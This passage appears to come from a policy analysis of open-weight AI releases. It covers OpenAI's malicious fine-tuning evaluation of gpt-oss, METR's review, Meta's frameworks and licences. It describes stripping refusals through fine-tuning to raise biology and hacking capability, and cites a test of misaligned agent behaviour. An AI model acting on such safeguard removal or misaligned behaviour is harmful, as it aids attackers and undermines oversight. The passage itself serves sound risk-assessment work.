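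The main closed model used for comparison was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the company had judged to be below High. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals. The open models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### The biology results

The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four main biology tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
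|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down (Tacit Knowledge) | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats (Gryphon Free Response) | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Diagnosing faults in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Lower | Significantly higher than all three |

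SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points below OpenAI's best closed model on tacit knowledge, rather than 1 point above it. Its scores may come from a different version of gpt-oss, and either difference is too small to matter much.

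Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier. They call the net new harm "limited" in the abstract of the later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

That is a reasonable reading of the four tests together, but TroubleshootingBench deserves extra weight because no model could have memorised the answers. Experts wrote its questions from procedures they had used and that can't be found online. Even the original gpt-oss did significantly better on it than its open rivals.

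Scoring below o3 was also only mildly reassuring, because o3 was close to the High level. On three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, o3 had beaten the expert baseline.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web, rather than from teaching it more biology. An attacker might therefore achieve much of the biology capability in OpenAI's worst case for far less than a million dollars. OpenAI's pretraining filter had little visible effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose biology data hadn't been reduced in the same way.

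### The cyber security results

Further training barely helped with hacking. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. OpenAI also had the models try to attack five simulated computer networks, and no model completed any of the attacks without hints.

The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the fine-tuning had no hidden ability to uncover. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, using tools poorly or abandoning a promising approach too early. Other ways of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points.

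An attacker can also keep trying. OpenAI estimated the effect of this with a formula for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here p is the chance of success on the first attempt, and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If attempts are independent, α is 1, and an attacker with p at 5% would need about 27 attempts for a 75% chance of success. If α is 0.5, the same attacker would need about 730.

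OpenAI fitted the formula to its results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone using their own computer to search published code for weaknesses, but an attacker who failed hundreds of times on a company's live network would probably be noticed.

### What the test could have missed

OpenAI's estimate isn't an upper limit, because an attacker who improved on any part of OpenAI's method could end up with a more dangerous model. The training dataset was fairly small and left out some skills, such as exploiting previously unknown flaws in real software. The model had only basic tools, and OpenAI didn't try to restore the knowledge it had filtered out before pretraining.

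The comparison with other open models was uneven because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, gpt-oss, for harm. Wallace and colleagues expect that this and most other differences in the setup favoured gpt-oss, so the test probably overstated how much the release would add to the harmful capabilities already available. But the test didn't measure how harmful DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen could become if fine-tuned the same way.

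### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method before it ran the final experiments. One was METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned o4-mini, then met the researchers to ask questions. The preliminary results were for o4-mini because OpenAI hadn't yet run the experiments on gpt-oss.

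METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI had limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

In response to the review, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and reran all the models on it. It trained gpt-oss on material closer to that test, which mattered because ProtocolQA was the one earlier biology test on which o3 hadn't beaten the experts. OpenAI also stated its assumptions about the attacker and reported results for a model with only its refusals removed, which helps readers tell whether a model refused or lacked the ability to answer.

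OpenAI says it adopted nine of the recommendations. METR's table lists eight as adopted and one urgent recommendation as only partly addressed, which may explain the difference.

The remaining recommendation was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from High.

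The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. Someone else could misuse that model without doing any of the expensive training.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, though at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

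### How the 2025 results have dated

The open models in OpenAI's comparison are now old. Lambert wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (October 2026) that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be ahead of the best Western one without two new releases, Meta's Muse Spark Open and American company Reflection's Beam. So gpt-oss adds less to what is available than it did in 2025.

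The cyber results became outdated even faster. No model in OpenAI's test could finish an attack on a simulated network without hints, but in 2026 both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro completed attacks on other simulated networks. The results aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is far too large to be explained by the difference in networks.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it estimated the worst that a skilled attacker could do with the model. That estimate may now be out of date even though the weights haven't changed, because attackers have better training methods and tools.

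### What later developers tested

Some later developers have assessed risk by comparing their models with others, without fine-tuning their own models for harm. In 2025, Meta released Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for programming. Meta compared it with Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b, found it generally no more capable than they were, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningful risk. *CWM* (2025), the technical paper, summarises this assessment, and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes it in full.

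Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 Cybench challenges, the same as Qwen3-Coder and one fewer than gpt-oss. None of the four models tested took over any of the ten practice machines.

Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. This is a weak assumption for an open-weight model, because one expert can remove the refusals and upload the result for people with no expertise to download. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models were already public.

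Meta did not include malicious fine-tuning in its tests, which could have affected the results. In some hacking challenges, models described a general strategy instead of carrying it out, and Meta thought safety training might be the reason. It acknowledged that including malicious fine-tuning would make the tests more complete and said it planned to do so in future reports.

In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a good home computer. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, compares it with Google's Gemma 4 and two Chinese models. Meta measured all the scores below, which are percentages.

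| Test | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods (MBCT) | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 |
| Working with pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Biology knowledge related to threats (WMDP) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Chemistry knowledge related to threats (WMDP) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
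| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

Wallace and colleagues report that the average human expert scored 22% on the original virology test. All four models scored well above that, but the original includes images, which may make it harder than the version Meta used.

Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was about level with models of its size and unlikely to enable new threats. The card doesn't mention a test of a maliciously fine-tuned version. Because Muse Glimmer is weaker than the first Muse Spark, Meta inferred that its risk for cyber attacks and loss of control was moderate or lower. That inference is shaky because Meta had assessed Muse Spark as a hosted model, assuming users couldn't alter it.

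A worst-case test matters more for Muse Spark Open because Meta had judged that an earlier, hosted version without safeguards probably reached the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta says the open model met its framework's thresholds for release, but the announcement doesn't say whether the tests included malicious fine-tuning.

The outside tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, described earlier, measured the models as released. The results probably understate the danger of cyber attacks less than usual, because neither model refused the long hacking tasks. Removing refusals would add little to that danger, though further training might still make the models better at hacking. GLM-5.2 did decline some sensitive biology questions, so a modified version would probably help an attacker more with biology.

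### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI gave more weight to comparisons with existing models for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases. Meta's case for Code World Model depends almost entirely on them. The argument behind both is that a release should be judged by how much harm it adds. If H(S) is the harm to be expected when people have access to a set of models S, the marginal risk of releasing a new model m is

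$$\Delta(m) = H(S \cup \{m\}) - H(S)$$

If S already contains a model that is as capable, as cheap to run and as easy to modify as m, the difference is close to zero, and withholding m would protect almost nobody while depriving researchers and companies of a useful model. This argument is strong when applied to a single release, particularly because nobody can recall the older weights.

It works much less well for a series of releases. If developers release n models one after another, and Sᵢ is the set of available models after release i, the marginal risks add up to the whole change:

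$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta(m_i) = H(S_n) - H(S_0)$$

Small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. Suppose every developer accepts a model that scores up to 3 points above the best open rival on a test of dangerous knowledge. After ten such releases, the best open model could score 30 points higher than at the start, even though every developer had followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

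Developers use one another's releases as baselines. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models, and Meta then used gpt-oss as part of the baseline for Code World Model. Meta's baseline also included its own Llama 4 Maverick, so a developer's earlier release can help to justify its next one. Code World Model did little to raise the baseline, since it was mostly no better than the models already in it.

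The answer also depends on which models a developer puts in the baseline. Muse Glimmer seems to add nothing when compared with Kimi K3, the best open model, which outscored it on all six tests in the table. But Kimi K3 is much larger, while Muse Glimmer fits on one graphics card. Among models its size, Muse Glimmer was the best on two of the tests and led by 4.4 points on laboratory protocols. These smaller models are the more relevant comparison for an attacker who wants to work privately at home.

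A closed model is also a poor baseline, because attackers can't freely use every ability it has. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, open weights may also help attackers find flaws in similar closed models. Comparing benchmark scores doesn't measure that harm.

Supporters of the marginal-risk argument can accept most of these objections and still keep the comparison. A developer could combine it with a fixed limit and release no model above a certain level of danger, even if a rival has already published an equally dangerous one. OpenAI did something like this by also asking about the High level, although the limit is hard to check because its thresholds are secret. Developers could also fine-tune the baseline models as thoroughly as their own, and compare each release with a fixed reference, such as the models available in a particular year.

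The fixed limit is the most important of these remedies, but it is also the hardest to defend to a developer whose rivals ignore it, because withholding a model may prevent little harm once an equally dangerous one is public. The limit works best if all the leading developers observe it before anyone crosses it.

Someone also has to track the combined risk from open-weight models, because no single developer is responsible for measuring it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and act as they became more capable. Such monitoring can reveal a gradual rise in that risk.

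There is still no agreed limit to measure that rise against. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, and argues that their safety margin has to be set differently from that of hosted models.

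## How developers decide whether to release the weights

Developers have no common limit on the risk from open weights, so each applies its own rules. A company considers test results as well as how it will earn back the cost of training, what its rivals have already published, and what the law requires. It also has options besides fully open or fully closed release.

| Outcome | Who can get the weights | Example |
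|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Only the developer's staff | A model still in testing |
| Closed release | Nobody outside, though the public can use the model online | Muse Spark, April 2026 |
| Gated release | Applicants whom the developer approves | LLaMA, February 2023 |
| Smaller model only | Anyone, but the strongest model stays closed | Muse Glimmer, August 2026 |
| Delayed release | Anyone, after more tests or training | gpt-oss, August 2025 |
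| Open release | Anyone, at launch | Llama 2, July 2023 |

Gated access lets outside researchers study a model before the public has it, but it fails if a single recipient shares the files. After LLaMA leaked, the application process delayed only the people who followed the rules.

A developer can also hold back one size of model in a family. Meta withheld the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model because it hadn't had time to red-team it sufficiently, and never published it. But a month after withholding it, Meta released Code Llama, a set of programming models made by training Llama 2 further, including one made from the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2.

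### What a delay is worth

OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss twice in the summer of 2025. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the delay to an unexpected research result. In July he said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and pointed out that nobody could pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August.

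A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a release brings 10 units of benefit a month for a year, and there is a probability p that the model will cause 1,000 units of harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of 120 − 1,000p. If two more months of testing would reliably reveal the danger, waiting is worth 100(1 − p), because the developer loses two months of benefit and withholds a dangerous model altogether. Waiting is better when

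$$100(1-p) > 120 - 1000p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{20}{900} \approx 2.2\%$$

Suppose instead that the model is hosted, and the developer can withdraw it early enough to limit the harm to 100 units, but loses the benefits by doing so. Releasing now is worth 120 − 220p, so waiting is better only if p is above about 17%. The same doubt about a model can therefore justify delaying the release of its weights but not its launch as a hosted service. These numbers are invented, and real tests don't reliably reveal danger, which makes waiting less valuable than in this example.

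### Meta's first framework

In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) published rules that tie a model's release to its test results. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cyber attacks and chemical or biological weapons, and described threat scenarios that could lead to each one. In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skill gain enough scientific ability to carry out complex laboratory work. Meta then rated each model by how much it would help someone carry out a scenario.

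Meta would class a model as "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that the scenario wouldn't happen without that model. If Meta couldn't reduce the risk, it would stop developing the model. A model was "high" if it helped significantly but not enough to make the scenario possible, and Meta would keep it inside a core research team while it tried to reduce the risk. A model that helped less than that was "moderate", and Meta could release it.

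The word "uniquely" made the critical level hard to reach, because if two published models could each guide a novice through the same scenario, neither was unique. Meta also included an outcome only if nobody could already achieve it with existing tools, and other companies' models could count as existing tools. The framework's definitions therefore had the same weakness as the marginal-risk argument.

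After a critical rating, Meta would also check whether other barriers still stood between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and rate the model again, possibly lowering the rating to "high". This is reasonable if the barriers are real, but it allowed Meta to change the standard after seeing the result.

### The 2026 revision

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the first version on 7 April 2026. It added loss of control as a third area and changed what each level means.

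| Level | Rule in 2025 | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk: stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk: continue only with safeguards |
| High | The model gives significant help: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute: deploy once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
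| Moderate | No significant help: release | The model could not substantially contribute: deploy |

Several of the changes make it easier for a model to be rated high. A model only has to be a material factor in a scenario to "substantially contribute" to it, even if other models could play the same part. When Meta assesses whether existing tools already make an outcome possible, it now excludes general-purpose AI from those tools, so a rival's release no longer removes an outcome from the list. The main cyber scenario used to require breaking into a fully patched company network with the best available protection. It now requires breaking into one with typical protection and causing mass casualties or significant financial loss.

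However, the consequences became milder. "Do not release" became "deploy with mitigations", and "stop" became "develop with mitigations". The difference is smaller than those labels suggest, because under the 2025 version Meta also had to try to bring a high-risk model down to moderate risk. But the new version drops the 2025 version's explicit rule against releasing a high-risk model outside the company.

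Meta launched Muse Spark the day after publishing the revision, and rated the model as probably high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. It is unclear whether the model would also have been rated high-risk under the 2025 wording, when the test was whether a model gave significant help. The timing still suggests that Meta had Muse Spark in mind when it rewrote the rules.

Under the revised framework, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, supervises the director and leads the team that builds the models, so he has an interest in launching them. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases met them, according to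 Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open two months later doesn't mention a review by the board.

### What the rules demand of open weights

Under the 2026 framework, Meta judges safeguards against the attackers that a given kind of release would face. It considers people who try jailbreaks if the model is hosted, and also people who train the model further if the weights are open. If Meta might open a model, it commits to training that model on the dangerous subjects to estimate the upper limit of what it could do. Meta left out this kind of worst-case test for Code World Model.

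Taken literally, these rules make it very hard to release the weights of a model that would be high-risk without safeguards. Developers can't monitor downloaded copies as they can a hosted model, so the model's refusals would have to withstand further training, and no published method achieves that. In practice, the model would need to lack the dangerous ability.

Meta's numerical example is less strict. A model above the moderate level should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the prompts in the BioTIER biology test, and at least 40% when attackers use typical adversarial methods. A model could therefore pass even if an attacker got unsafe answers to as many as 60% of the prompts. Meta says it may raise these thresholds where the risk is greater, but it gives no separate figure for a model that somebody has fine-tuned.

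The loss-of-control limits are loose too. They allow a model to score up to 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour in agents, where lower is better. Meta measured 47.7% for its current model, Muse Spark, and 0.0% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The limit may therefore reflect how Muse Spark performs more than how much risk is acceptable.

The framework also allows staged access, an option between open and closed release. A model with strong cyber abilities could go first to major software providers and widely used open-source projects, so that they can fix flaws before attackers get the model. Meta also lists a limited deployment to vetted outsiders. If the model will eventually be open, staged access is useful only if it lasts long enough for the fixes to reach users.

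### Why Muse Spark launched closed

Zuckerberg signalled a change in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 only through its own products and a private preview for selected users. It already planned to release a version under an open-source licence, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026).

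Meta's Alexandr Wang said in May that safety checks had made Muse Spark unsuitable for open release. He gave his first interview about the model on 13 May, in Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026). In June he told Bloomberg that the model had triggered "high risk areas in the course of early training", especially in biology, and that other labs were running into the same problem, according to telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*.

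This explanation fits the safety report Meta had published in April, so it is more credible than a reason offered only afterwards. It also fits the revised framework, under which a high-risk model needs safeguards that a download can't include.

Keeping Muse Spark closed fits less well with the argument from marginal risk. Meta's tests found that an open model did better than Muse Spark on the difficult biological steps. If Meta had judged Muse Spark only by what it added to the models already available, biology would have been a weak reason to keep it closed. Meta was apparently using a stricter standard than it had used for Code World Model.

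Meta also had a business reason to keep the model closed. The Decoder pointed out at the launch that the company's spending on data centres and staff has to pay for itself eventually. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Llama had given Meta influence over how other people built AI, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. A company in that position might have kept its best model closed even if it had passed every safety test.

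### Glimmer, Spark Open and Wonder

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, and said it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. In early September it released Muse Spark 1.3 as a closed model and wouldn't say whether it would release the weights later, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Muse Wonder, an even stronger model, followed in October and was also closed. Meta released Muse Spark Open a few days later, on 15 October.

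Some observers suspected that Muse Spark Open was version 1.3, weakened by extra safety training. Lambert thought it much more likely to be a safety-trained version 1.2, which would mean that the training had lowered the model's score by only one point on a common index of ability. That reading matches Meta's August announcement and PyTorch's description of the release.

Competition probably affected the timing. Reflection and Mistral had announced strong open models that same week, and Meta released its weights before either of them. Muse Spark Open was less capable than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download. Releasing its weights in October therefore helped competitors and attackers less than releasing those of the first Muse Spark in April would have.

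### What Meta hasn't explained

Muse Spark was high-risk without safeguards in April, but a later version met the requirements for open release in October. Meta may have removed some of the model's dangerous knowledge or found that its refusals survived further training. It may also have changed the thresholds, since it judged the open model under a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and the framework it used in April had a different name. The announcement mentions only additional safety training and strong results.

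The model card describes the open version as more robust against misuse when it runs without other protections, but still recommends adding them. Neither statement covers how the model behaves after someone has trained it to comply with harmful requests.

Under the April framework, Meta also promised a preparedness report "in a timely manner" for each major release, open or closed, and an update whenever a closed model became open. The full report on Muse Spark Open still seems to be missing, so Meta appears not to have kept that promise, unless the newer framework changed it.

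Meta's reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed are even vaguer. Wang said that, for security and performance reasons, the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). "Security" could mean preventing misuse by the public or protecting Meta's work from competitors, and it isn't clear why performance would be a reason to withhold weights.

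Safety concerns and business interests would both lead Meta to release the weights of older and smaller models while keeping its newest one closed, so the release pattern can't show which mattered more. A better test would be whether Meta releases a leading model that it has rated as moderate risk in every area. If it kept that model closed, safety could hardly be the main reason.

### The case for opening weights

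In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, the sole owner of a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had such a system, people would use them to repair their software. Zuckerberg also doubts that any single AI could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict.

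On cyber security, Zuckerberg points to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair, and to companies such as Hugging Face that had recently used open models to patch weaknesses during security incidents. He argues that defenders would also have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. On biological weapons, he argues for humility, writing that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have seldom done so, perhaps because there is little money in it.

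The essay also proposes that leading labs commit engineers to protecting critical infrastructure and share unfinished versions of their models with the government, so officials can find and fix weaknesses before launch.

Much of this is an argument for wide access, which a free hosted service could also provide. But the owner of a hosted service can raise prices, change the model or cut people off, so anyone who worries mainly about a few companies holding too much power has a reason to prefer open weights to free hosted access. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes Zuckerberg saying that it "would be a mistake to restrict" open-source AI.

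In September Zuckerberg went further and called it "quite dangerous" that some labs train more advanced models without releasing them, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. Kitson contrasts this with Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed. The two positions are compatible if he was objecting to models that nobody outside a lab can use in any form, but keeping Muse Wonder closed still gives Meta the kind of control that the essay warns about.

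Meta's framework gives some support to the complaint, because it treats loss of control as about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including purely internal use. Keeping weights private protects against misuse by outsiders, but it doesn't help if a lab loses control of its own model.

### The case against

The balance-of-power argument works best where both sides have the same task, as when two lawyers argue before one judge. In computer security, an attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to repair all of them and wait for users to install the repairs. GLM-5.3 built attacks from Firefox fixes that defenders had already written but that hadn't yet reached users. Extra computing power would also help a large bank more than a small hospital.

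Open weights also weaken one of the safeguards the essay proposes. Zuckerberg wants labs to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, but a lab can't do this when those people run downloaded copies.

Biology is a harder case, because nobody can protect people against a new disease as fast as a company can patch software. There have been few biological attacks, but the necessary skill was also scarce during that time. In the first biological scenario in Meta's framework, small groups without much skill get expert help. The record may still be reassuring about motives, since few people seem to want such weapons, but it would take only a few people to carry out an attack.

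Some critics reject Zuckerberg's argument, made in an earlier essay, that governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to check bad actors. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, replied in Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent", and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to keep themselves in power. A state that can build its own models could do this without open weights, but open weights save it the expense.

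Anthony Aguirre, also of the Future of Life Institute, opposes the race towards superintelligence itself. In Fortune (2026), he responded to the August essay by calling on governments to arrange a pause on advanced AI development and to favour tools that people can control. On this view, whether anyone builds a superintelligent model matters more than who holds its weights. A pause would have to cover closed labs too, so his objection doesn't favour companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic over Meta.

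The arguments on both sides depend on how capable the model is. For a model like Muse Glimmer, which is close in capability to others that anyone can download, the benefits of openness are clear and the added danger is small. For a model that could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the fact that a release can't be undone is a strong reason to wait, and the balance-of-power argument gives no account of how the first attack would be stopped. The difficult cases lie in between, where a developer suspects a danger but can't confirm it. Muse Spark was one such case in April, when Meta rated it high because it couldn't rule the danger out.

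### How US policy affects the choice

American policy currently does more to encourage open releases by American companies than to restrain them. Federal testing before release is voluntary, and a framework from August 2026 reportedly exempts American open-weight models from it, probably to help them catch up with Chinese ones. But the exemption removes a check from the one kind of release that a developer can't correct afterwards. Testing a hosted model in the week after launch is nearly as useful as testing it in the week before, because the developer can still correct it.

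The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 showed that open models can be tested in advance. An American company can still ask for such a test, but under the exemption it is not officially expected to.

Competition with China also affects how companies present their releases. Kitson reports that Wang expects open models to dominate the industry and wants the centre of that work to stay in the United States. He also expects Chinese developers to build on Muse Spark Open, which he sees as a good result. If American policy treats the spread of American weights as a national advantage, a company that withholds its weights for safety loses government goodwill as well as users.

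The closed developers OpenAI and Anthropic have instead lobbied Washington for help against large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Their complaint is partly commercial, but it also bears on safety, because if rivals can copy a closed model's abilities through its answers and then publish the resulting model, keeping the original weights private only delays the spread of those abilities.

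The United States has also begun to limit the use of Chinese models. TechCentral reported on 21 October 2026 that federal agencies may no longer use DeepSeek. Such a ban can protect government data and gives American open models a more secure market. It has little effect on what criminals can download, because DeepSeek is based in China and decides there whether to publish its weights.

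## What the licences allow, forbid and charge for

A developer can't recall its weights after release, but it can use the licence to set conditions on how people use them and sometimes to charge large companies.

### The Llama 2 Community License

Meta's licence for Llama 2 gives anyone a free, worldwide right to use, change and redistribute the model, including for business. It also sets conditions, most of which reappear in some form in later custom licences.

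A company must ask Meta for a separate licence to use Llama 2 if the products of the company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Meta can refuse at its "sole discretion". Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so the relevant month was June (Fortune, 2023). A start-up that reached a billion users two years later could keep using Llama 2 without asking. In effect, the clause applied only to a handful of existing rivals, though it didn't name them. Lambert, then at Hugging Face, told Fortune that Meta had probably studied its competitors and wanted some control over who used the model.

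Llama 2's licence also forbids all users from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except derivatives of Llama 2. A company that has Llama 2 write 10,000 answers to customers' questions may fine-tune Llama 2 on those answers, but not Mistral 7B. The ban also covers some safety work. A company that uses Llama 2 to label harmful prompts can't train a filter on the labels if the filter is a large language model from another family.

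The licence also makes Meta's acceptable use policy binding. The policy forbids illegal uses, uses that could cause death or injury (including military ones), and deception, such as presenting the model's output as a person's writing. It also requires developers to tell their users about known dangers of the product. Some of these rules are broad enough to cover legitimate work. For example, the policy forbids creating malicious code and has no clear exception for a security team that attacks its own systems to find weaknesses.

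Anyone who passes on Llama 2 has to include a copy of the agreement and a short notice crediting Meta. If a user breaks any of the terms, Meta may end the agreement. The user then has to stop using the model and delete it, though Meta depends on them to do so. The licence also ends for anyone who sues Meta claiming that the model or its outputs infringe their intellectual property.

### What Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 changed

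Meta's *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, from July 2024, replaced the ban on improving other models with a naming rule. Anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Products that contain Llama must display "Built with Llama".

This was a substantial concession, since it let companies use the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to generate training data for smaller models from other developers. But the naming rule works only if no other developer copies it, because the name of a model trained on the outputs of two families can't begin with both family names.

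Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* keeps the threshold of 700 million users, but users are counted for the month before each version's release. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives a release date of 25 September 2024, so its count is for August 2024. A company below the threshold for Llama 2 could therefore be above it for Llama 4.

Llama 3.2 also introduced a regional limit. Its acceptable use policy doesn't license the multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, to people who live in the European Union or companies with their main place of business there. They could still use Llama 3.2's text-only models, but all the Llama 4 models are multimodal, so the same rule excludes them from the whole family. People in the EU may still use products that others have built with the models, so the staff of a Berlin company that can't host Llama 4 can use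 a Californian company's app that contains it.

In 2024 Meta said it was withholding multimodal models from the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. The restriction is in the acceptable use policy, not the main agreement, so anyone who reads only the agreement will miss it.

### MIT and Apache 2.0

Permissive licences contain none of these conditions. Lambert lists DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 under MIT, and Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, although Alibaba has published some Qwen models on other terms. Meta chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer, according to Hugging Face (2026).

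The MIT licence lets people use, change, sell and sublicense the work as long as they include the copyright and permission notices in all copies. Apache 2.0 also requires people who pass on changed files to mark them as changed, and it grants a licence to any patents that contributors hold on the work. That patent licence ends for anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent of their own. For a large company, the patent terms can be an advantage over MIT, which doesn't mention patents.

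Neither licence restricts what people do with the model. Someone who uses DeepSeek for fraud breaks the law in most countries but doesn't break the MIT licence. OpenAI published a short usage policy with gpt-oss, but it requires users to do little more than obey the law.

Models in the same family can have different licences. Muse Glimmer is under Apache 2.0, while Muse Spark Open has a custom licence. Zhipu wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3 but released the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under MIT, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms. In both cases the developer applied custom conditions only to the stronger model. A model can also be subject to more than one licence. DeepSeek trained some small versions of R1 from Llama models, and Meta's terms still apply to those, even though DeepSeek's own contribution is under MIT.

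### Licences that restrict behaviour

In 2022, an international group of researchers called BigScience released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, under one of the first licences designed to control how people use a language model. Such behavioural-use licences allow free use, modification and sale but list forbidden uses. BLOOM's list includes giving medical advice, predicting whether a person will commit a crime, making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, and publishing generated text without clearly stating that a machine wrote it.

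The licence requires anyone who distributes BLOOM or a derivative to include these restrictions as an enforceable term in their agreement with the next recipient. Hosting the model for others counts as distribution, and a model trained on BLOOM's outputs to behave like it counts as a derivative.

Google's terms for Gemma 1 to 3 worked in much the same way, with a separate policy of prohibited uses that Google could update. They also gave Google the right to restrict use, "remotely or otherwise", if it reasonably believed that someone was breaking the terms. This alarmed some companies, because Google's belief alone might force them to stop using Gemma in a product they had already built. Google has no technical means of switching off a copy on somebody else's computer, so the clause mattered mainly for copies on Google's own servers and as a basis for a legal demand. Google dropped these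 terms when it moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0.

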